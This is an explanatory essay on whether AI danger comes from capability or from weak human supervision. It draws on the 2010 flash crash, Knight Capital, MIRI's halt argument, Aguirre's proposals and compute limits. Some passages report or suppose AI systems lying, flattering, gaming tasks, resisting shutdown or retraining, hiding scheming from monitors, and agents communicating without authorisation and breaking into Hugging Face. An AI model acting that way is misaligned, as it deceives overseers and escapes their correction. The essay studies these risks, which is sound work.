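# Whether AI Danger Comes from Capability Itself or from Weak Human Supervision, and What Follows for Policy

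## The two diagnoses and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, find security flaws and work on tasks for hours without a person directing each step. Many researchers, officials and executives accept that such systems could do serious harm, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute the danger to capability, meaning what a system can do at its best, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or proving a theorem. Others attribute it to weak supervision, where supervision means people's ability to see what a system does, judge it and stop it in time, with or without tools.

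If the danger comes from capability itself, governments should stop or cap development. If it comes from weak human supervision, they should improve supervision, or slow development until supervision catches up.

The capability diagnosis is the view that danger grows with capability and that nobody can rely on supervision to offset it. In the strongest form of this view, supervision often works, but it has to keep working for every copy of a system, in every organisation that runs one, while the system's ability rises and the supervisors' does not. A system that can break into a power grid's control software may do so because a criminal told it to, or because breaking in was the shortest route to finishing some other task. Supervisors have to catch both kinds of break-in, which would be unnecessary if the system lacked the ability.

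The supervision diagnosis holds that danger comes from capability outpacing supervision, so closing the gap would remove most of it. Capability alone is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous. A mediocre program with direct access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a brilliant one that needs a clerk to approve every payment. *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, an opinion article by Tondapu, the head of a software firm, similarly distinguishes an AI that flags a suspicious transaction, which supplies information, from one that can freeze the account, which exercises authority. He would set limits based on an action's consequences and reversibility. He writes that "time alone is not a safety mechanism", so he doubts that a slowdown would achieve much by itself.

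The gap between the two quantities can be written as a subtraction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the expression

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens. They attach warnings to this. Nobody has a common scale for the two terms, a widening gap proves nothing if existing safeguards have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Even as shorthand, though, the expression locates the dispute fairly well. On the supervision diagnosis, people can raise C_control about as fast as C_AI if they put in the effort or slow down. On the capability diagnosis, C_control has a ceiling somewhere near the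 limits of human comprehension, and C_AI has none in sight.

### Wiener and Good

Both ideas are more than sixty years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are, simply because it acts faster than they do. By the time a driver reacts and brakes, the car may have hit the wall. Being able to understand what a machine is doing doesn't help if the understanding comes after the machine has acted. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to keep pace with their performance, and that anyone who starts a process too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt should be sure they have given it the right purpose. His plainest example requires no intelligence in the machine. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts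 its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote the checkers-playing program that Wiener had discussed, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. His argument is compatible with the loss of the factory, since the machinery did exactly what the owner had instructed.

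Wiener mostly blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". But he also made a capability argument in the *Science* article. He wrote that a slave-owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought machines came closer to dominance as they operated at higher levels.

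The classic source of the capability diagnosis is the British statistician Irving John Good. A report by Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already contained the idea that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. The usual form of the argument comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore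 be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings tend to drop this proviso, as a book extract in Gizmodo points out.

Supervisors would need such a machine's cooperation even if they had a year to examine it, so the problem does not depend on how quickly they react. Yet Good opens his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Present-day advocates of a halt accept much of his premise but give the opposite advice.

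### The speed gap and the understanding gap

Supervision can fall short in two ways. A speed gap exists when a system acts faster, or in greater volume, than people can review. An understanding gap exists when people have time to review an action but cannot tell whether it is safe. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, and called the operator's job of monitoring the computer "an impossible task". The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. And if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

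People can close a speed gap by hiring more reviewers or slowing the system down. Consider an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code shell. Suppose it takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Twenty reviewers can keep up. A company that can afford only ten can run the agent at half speed. Bainbridge recommended something similar. Where an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer should make them at a rate and by methods the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. The loss of efficiency may be considerable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can undermine agents' ability to work unattended, which is what makes them worth deploying.

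Organisations can also leave the speed gap open and keep the reviewers anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review earlier research and describe the same fatigue. They add that people who rely on automation for long periods slowly lose some of the skill and attention that reviewing requires. If the speed gap stays open, it can therefore turn into an understanding gap.

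Extra reviewers do much less for an understanding gap, because people who share a blind spot will all approve the same bad action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Looking harder at the output may not be enough either, because an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) therefore treats "epistemic access", roughly seeing enough of how the system works to understand it, as a condition of meaningful oversight.

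At this point the two diagnoses begin to merge. If reviewers' skill stays fixed while the system improves, they can judge a shrinking share of what it does, so capability itself widens the gap. Mitchell and colleagues describe how overseers once had to check a single prediction or risk score, then long passages of text or code with no single correct answer, and now sequences of actions whose reasons they sometimes cannot recover. Developers currently monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said this may work less well as advanced models do more computation without writing it out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, saying that something vastly beyond human understanding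 may also be beyond human control, even if its developers have given it exactly the aims they intended.

The two diagnoses only partly merge, though. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects that the right evidence would have revealed, so better tools or training might have helped them catch those defects without making the agent less capable. Some work is also far easier to check than to do. For example, proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof that none of its users could have found. Supervisors can also use AI themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, counts well-directed AI systems among the best defences against carelessly built ones. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the tools for checking improve as fast as the systems people need to check, which is an empirical question.

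### How much harm a failure does before someone stops it

A rough formula shows when faster supervision helps:

harm = harmful actions per hour × harm per action × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

Suppose an agent that issues refunds starts making 600 wrong ones an hour, at $20 each. Staff take five hours to notice and another hour to shut it down, so the loss is 600 × $20 × 6, or $72,000. If staff notice after two hours instead, the agent makes wrong refunds for only three hours and the loss falls to $36,000. Running the agent at half speed would have saved the same amount.

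Suppose the company now replaces the agent with one that works ten times as fast and keeps the same staff. The same six-hour failure would cost $720,000. To hold the loss at $72,000, staff would have to detect and stop the failure within 36 minutes, but stopping it takes an hour, so even instant detection would leave a loss of $120,000. Supervision has to improve in proportion to the system, and in every part of the response.

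The formula represents an understanding gap as a longer time to detect, with no upper limit. For example, according to a commentary in the security publication War on the Rocks, unauthorised communication among OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May 2026, but people there did not recognise its significance until an alert in July.

The second calculation concerns an agent with access to a hospital's patient records. Suppose it posts the entire database on a public website, at a cost of $50 million. The loss is the same whether staff respond in six minutes or six hours. At one action an hour and a six-minute delay, the formula would give a loss of $5 million, which is meaningless because the agent discloses the whole database in a single action. The formula applies only while harms are still adding up. When the first action is irreversible and does all the damage, the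 time to detect it doesn't affect the loss.

Safeguards then have to come before the action. A reviewer who examines every outgoing transfer and catches nine in ten bad ones cuts the expected loss to $5 million. A reviewer who understands less and catches half leaves it at $25 million. Removing the agent's access to the records is in effect a single advance review of a whole class of actions. An agent that cannot extract the records causes no loss, whatever the reviewer does. *Regulating AI Agents* warns, for the same reason, that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may be useless against consequential and irreversible actions.

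Bainbridge had already applied this reasoning to industrial plants. Some failures, such as those in a pressurised-water reactor, can develop within seconds. For these she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Her argument against building it rests entirely on the limits of supervision.

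### Two questions to put to a case

Two counterfactual questions help to separate the diagnoses:

1. Would better supervision of the same system have prevented the harm?
2. Would a less capable system under the same supervision have caused it?

If better supervision would have prevented the harm and lower capability would not, the case favours the supervision diagnosis. If lower capability would have prevented it and better supervision would not, the case favours the capability diagnosis. If either remedy would have worked, the choice between them depends on cost and on which one people would actually have carried out. If neither would have worked, the fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in the purpose people gave the system.

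The questions should consider only realistic alternatives. A perfect supervisor would prevent every harm, so "better supervision" has to mean supervision that people could have provided at the time without an unreasonable burden. Similarly, a pocket calculator can't break into anything, so the less capable system still has to be good enough to do the job people wanted done.

In Wiener's bottle factory example, the answer to both questions is yes, because a monthly stock report would have saved the owner, and cruder machinery running at the same rate would have ruined him too. His example of a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons is harder. The machine trains on war games whose scoring does not match what its country wants. Supervision after a launch comes too late, and to prevent one, supervisors would have to find the flaw in a strategy that the machine's own designers may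 be unable to follow. A simpler machine with fixed rules would be easier to inspect, but it could also launch by mistake. Better supervision therefore probably would not prevent the harm, and it is unclear whether a less capable machine would also cause it.

The second question can also be asked with capability raised rather than lowered. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning the same mismatch between the agents' aims and their developers' intentions. He thinks such a swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei favours better supervision, but in this argument capability determines the size of the harm.

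Past accidents are also an uneven test because people who fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, are making a claim about systems that nobody has built. Accidents that a better alarm would have prevented cannot refute that claim, however many there are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He still considers the standard of care that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate" for a company heading towards superintelligence.

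### The diagnosis behind each policy

| Policy | What it does | Diagnosis it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops development beyond some capability, with no fixed end date | Capability |
| Pause | Stops development until a set date, or until developers meet stated conditions | Supervision, if people expect safeguards to catch up; capability, if they intend a first step towards a halt |
| Pacing | Slows capability progress so that safety work can keep up | Supervision |
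| Capability thresholds | Require extra safeguards, or a stop, beyond a measured level of capability | Both: capability triggers the rule, and the quality of supervision can decide whether work continues |
| Supervision requirements | Oblige developers or users to monitor systems and be able to intervene | Supervision |

A pause is the hardest policy to classify. According to War on the Rocks, the March 2023 open letter called for a pause, with development to resume once adequate safeguards were in place. That condition presupposes that safeguards can become adequate. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers would have had little to study during it. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

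Support for a policy is also weak evidence of what someone believes about the cause. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November 2026 and observes that neither involves stopping development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone convinced of the capability diagnosis could agree that a halt is infeasible and settle for pacing. Only "undesirable" bears on the diagnosis, and Amodei supports it partly by saying he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

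## Two trading failures, 2010 and 2012: simple programs acting faster than people could stop them

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroking firm Knight Capital made a software mistake that took 45 minutes to stop and cost it more than $460 million. In both cases, simple computer programs did the trading by following a few fixed rules. Machine intelligence caused neither failure, so together they come close to a test of the effect of speed alone.

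### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the standard account of what became known as the flash crash. It is a joint report by the staffs of the two US regulators that oversee the markets involved, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held.

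The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that adjusted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Volume was a bad guide to how easily the fund could find buyers that afternoon, though heavy trading is usually a good sign for a large seller. Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at great speed and never hold much for long. They bought contracts from the fund and soon began reselling them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, which made the program sell faster. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.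 The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The high-frequency traders' programs seem to have been working normally. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade and found that these firms traded the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. All the middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The regulators drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two accounts are not independent.

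Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said its contracts made up only 1% of the day's trading. But the crash happened within minutes, so the day's total is the wrong comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. In the same period, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, so the program's sales exceeded the entire shortfall.

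At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The safeguard acts when a chain of orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

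CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. The exchange had an interest in saying so, and a single event can't prove it, but the regulators' timeline offers some support. After the pause, the fund's program kept selling under the same rule that had helped cause the crash at 2:44. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51 without visible harm. Buyers had had time to arrive by then, and prices climbed during the sales.

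Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to judge whether the price data were wrong and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Others went back to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

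Pausing therefore helped one market and harmed another on the same afternoon. CME stopped buyers and sellers together, and the E-mini traded nowhere else. The firms paused separately, which removed buyers from the share markets while sell orders kept arriving.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

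According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight installed new code in July 2012 that was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server the setting still activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

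Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them. The faulty code processed 212 small customer orders meant for the opening auction. In the 45 minutes after the market opened, the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

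Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The router kept trading while they searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

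So the program's speed is only part of the explanation, because forty-five minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a router. Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but not what it was, even though the firm's engineers could have read the program line by line. The firm also had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect.

The harm formula gives a rough estimate of what an earlier stop would have saved. Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If it had disconnected the router after five minutes, it would have lost around $50 million. This estimate uses an average rate, but the real loss came from unwanted shareholdings and did not build up evenly. The failed repair must also have made some of the later minutes more expensive.

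An automatic limit would have saved far more. Knight ended up with unintended positions of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so if Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the limit would have stopped trading in roughly the first second, faster than any human supervisor could have reacted. People could still have prevented the failure cheaply beforehand. The SEC concluded that either a check by a second technician or a procedure for monitoring the e-mails could have averted it.

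### What the failures say about capability

Better supervision would very probably have prevented Knight's loss, and would have taken a technician only a few minutes. A less capable program seems less likely to have helped, since Power Peg could already do very little. The SEC blamed the combination of fast trading and missing controls, which can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Wiener made a similar argument in 1960.

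In the flash crash, a more capable program might well have done less damage. The mutual fund company had previously sold just as many contracts without causing a crash, using programs that took price into account. A rule against sophisticated trading software could have left the company with only crude programs.

Someone who thinks the danger comes from capability itself can accept all of this, since accidents with simple programs do not test a claim about superintelligence. One could also fairly object that trading 1,500 times a second is itself a capability, but the remedy would then be to limit the rate of trading, which is much narrower than limiting what trading programs can work out.

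### Circuit breakers and pre-trade checks

Regulators and exchanges responded with rules about prices and orders. By late May 2010 the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far, had covered the whole US share market since 1988, and the exchanges revised them in 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

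The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run automatic checks before a trade happens. The checks must block an order if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate. None of these rules limits how sophisticated a trading program may be.

The market access rule already required supervision when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, but it fixed only that particular problem. The SEC acted on the breach only after the 2012 losses, fining Knight $12 million in what SEC (2013)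 described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The evidence on market-wide circuit breakers is moderately favourable. They halted US trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rules and could not compare the results with a market that had no halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. That doesn't make the halts a failure, because investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. In 2010, by contrast, prices fell because buyers could not arrive in time, which a pause could fix.

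Circuit breakers can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced breakers with triggers at 5% and 7%. They closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them after critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. The MWCB Working Group opposed lowering the first US trigger to 5%, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers set too low.

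### How far the analogy extends to AI agents

A circuit breaker needs something to measure, and markets supply a price many times a second. Some AI agents' actions can also be measured. A company could cap the total value of refunds an agent issues in an hour, much as Knight could have capped its router's positions. An agent that writes software is harder to limit this way, because one altered line may matter more than a thousand others.

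Exchanges could also undo some of the damage in 2010, because a trade is an entry in a record that they control. This has limits even in finance, as Knight's losses show. People can reverse some of an agent's actions, such as edits to a document with saved earlier versions, but not a disclosure like that of the patient records in the earlier example.

Developers have only partial control over where their AI runs and acts. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can stop every copy at once, much as CME could stop all trading in the E-mini. It loses that power if it publishes the model for others to run. Agents can also act on other organisations' systems, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and switching the agents off does not undo what they have done there.

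Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, uses the flash crash to explain what he calls a "flash war", in which two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate the fighting before commanders can intervene. In *Army of None* (2018), he stresses that no outside authority could halt the fighting as a market regulator can halt trading. The two governments would have to agree on a circuit breaker in advance, and each would have to trust the other to obey it.

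The biggest difference is that the programs of 2010 did not adapt to the breaker. The fund's program followed its 9% rule both before and after the pause. Chinese investors, by contrast, knew where the triggers were and may have changed their behaviour because of them. A capable AI agent could also adapt. If a spending limit kept it from finishing its task, it might split one large payment into several small ones, without any hostile aim. A breaker that reliably stops a simple program may therefore work less well on a more capable one, even if the breaker acts just as quickly.

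## The argument for halting development before superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk for about two decades, think a sufficiently capable system would get around every form of supervision simply because supervision stood in its way. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the case online, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, develop it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

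The argument has five premises, and someone could accept several of them and still reject the conclusion.

### The five premises

**Capability does not stop at the human level.** In about a year, Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of practice, without seeing a single human game. Machines also have a hardware advantage. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can give an AI ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. AI systems that design better AI could then speed up progress, as Good argued. It is hard to dispute that machines can exceed people, but how soon they would do so in every field is less certain. A Go program can play millions of practice games with a clear winner in each, and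 most scientific work offers nothing comparable.

**Training does not reliably instil the intended aims.** Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until an AI's outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it directly. Many different aims could produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which used to be a fair guide to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that human raters like. It already encourages flattery, and it breaks down when raters cannot understand what the system proposes, so the understanding gap affects how the system is made as well as how it is supervised.

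Current models provide some evidence for this premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. But a model that cheats on a coding test may still have mostly the right aims, so these failures don't establish that a more capable model's aims would be lethal. The evolution analogy is suggestive at best, because developers can inspect a model, change its training data and try again, and natural selection could do none of this deliberately.

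**Most aims give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.** The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it dislikes its opponent. Similarly, more money, computing power and influence would help a system achieve almost any long-term aim, and being switched off would make success less likely. The system also has a reason to resist retraining, because a version with new aims would stop working towards the old ones. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that an indifferent system would tend to kill people as a side effect of using the world's resources.

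These reasons are stronger for some aims than for others. A system that aims only to finish a translation by noon gains little from seizing a power station. MIRI answers that customers want AI for long and difficult projects, which a system cannot complete unless it persists when something gets in its way, and that this persistence would also make it resist interference.

**A sufficiently capable system would win a conflict.** MIRI imagines such a system as, at minimum, the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would do about two centuries of thinking each week, and would defeat humanity as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. MIRI concedes that inventions would not arrive 10,000 times faster, because experiments and construction take time, but it expects careful planning and simulation to make up for much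 of the delay. Critics who distinguish capability from power specifically reject the premise that such a system would win.

**The first critical failure allows no retry.** After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades and regulators wrote new rules. If an AI took control of the world, nobody could undo the damage or change the rules afterwards. Tests run before a system could take over would not show how it would behave once it could, because its situation would be different. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Even a fairly unintelligent schemer would behave well until it had a real opportunity.

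### Why better monitoring might reveal the problem without solving it

The argument that supervision is insufficient depends on the premise that developers cannot try again after a serious failure. Supervisors seldom prevent every failure. They learn by stopping one, finding its cause and doing better next time. Developers could tolerate imperfect training if they could keep correcting it this way. If they cannot recover from the first serious failure, they have to be sure of a system's aims before giving it the chance to act on them, and current training methods do not give them that assurance.

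Suppose a monitoring tool finds that a new model is planning to deceive its developers. They could retrain the model until the tool finds nothing, but they may only have taught it to plan in ways the tool does not detect. They could delete it and train another by the same method, but they would have no reason to expect a different result. Or they could stop, while a less careful competitor carries on. MIRI writes that recognising the threat "is not sufficient to solve the problem". *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to alchemists who can see their colleagues going mad but don't know that mercury is the cause.

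This reasoning is sound, but part of it concerns competition rather than capability. If the monitoring tool were reliable and every developer acted on its warnings, nobody would run a dangerous model, so monitoring would prevent the disaster even if nobody knew how to build a safe model. A halt also requires every developer to comply, so competition alone is not a reason to prefer a halt to monitoring.

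Only the claim that no such tool will be reliable enough depends on capability. MIRI expects models to become better at deception as they become more capable. It also argues that the same machinery makes a system both effective and dangerous, so there is no separate component for bad behaviour that a tool could monitor. Better tools could in principle prove MIRI wrong.

If all five premises hold, no realistic improvement in supervision would prevent the catastrophe, and a less capable system under the same supervision would not cause it. But these answers to the two counterfactual questions follow from the premises, so they cannot be evidence for the premises in the way that the flash crash records are evidence about trading programs.

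### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, identifies the source of danger more narrowly. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the most acute risks to the combination of three properties:

- autonomy, or how independently a system acts;
- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle;
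- intelligence, or how well it performs them.

Aguirre wants to prevent the development of AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants developers to build many more systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI". AlphaGo, for example, was better at Go than any person but could do nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only within a narrow task. A system that knows a great deal about everything but only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre warns that systems with two of the properties would need a great deal of management.

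This account does not fit neatly under either diagnosis, because autonomy depends largely on how much a system does without human review. A brilliant general system is still supervised if a human must approve its every action, but Aguirre doubts that people would keep requiring approval. A chief executive whose rivals act instantly on good AI advice will feel pressure to do the same, and may end up merely clicking "yes, go ahead".

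He thinks supervising a superintelligence is close to impossible in principle. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster, and compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. He also cites the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle that, roughly, a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the system it controls has ways to vary.

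Taken literally, the principle would seem to imply that people cannot drive cars, since an engine has thousands of parts and a driver controls it with a few pedals. Drivers can do this because engineers designed the engine so that the pedals control what matters to the driver. Whether people could control a superintelligence through a few simple instructions therefore depends on whether developers could build it to follow them, so the argument again rests on the premise about aims. Aguirre acknowledges that the formal arguments for uncontrollability fall short of mathematical proof.

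### Calls for a pause and a prohibition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and that governments impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the leading developers continued to train larger models.

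Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he said the pause would be better than nothing but the letter asked for too little. He wanted to shut down all the large computing clusters used for AI, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over time.

The next major appeal, Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, was closer to his position. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". According to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, the signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder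 Steve Wozniak and former White House strategist Steve Bannon. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo. People may agree readily with a statement that does not mention a prohibition's drawbacks, so the poll is weak evidence that they would accept one in practice.

The statement sets no technical limit and leaves open who would decide whether a consensus exists. It is also compatible with both diagnoses, because a person could sign it whether they expect adequate supervision in ten years or never.

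MIRI's most immediate request is for an "off switch", meaning the legal authority, hardware records and chain of command that governments would need to shut down the most advanced AI projects. MIRI hopes this will attract wider support than a ban, because it would also help in smaller emergencies. Someone would have to decide when to use the switch, and MIRI thinks that decision must come before anyone builds a superintelligence.

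### Limits on computation

Governments cannot measure a model's capability before the model exists, so the detailed proposals limit computation instead. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Total training FLOP measures the computation used to make a model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the rate of computation, in training or when people use the finished model.

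Aguirre estimates that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running continuously at that speed would complete 10^24 operations in a little over a day, while sixteen would need about two years.

| Training computation | Proposed rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^22 FLOP | Officials must approve and monitor the training | Scher and colleagues |
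| Over 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training | Scher and colleagues |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Developers must report the computation used | Aguirre |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training | Aguirre |

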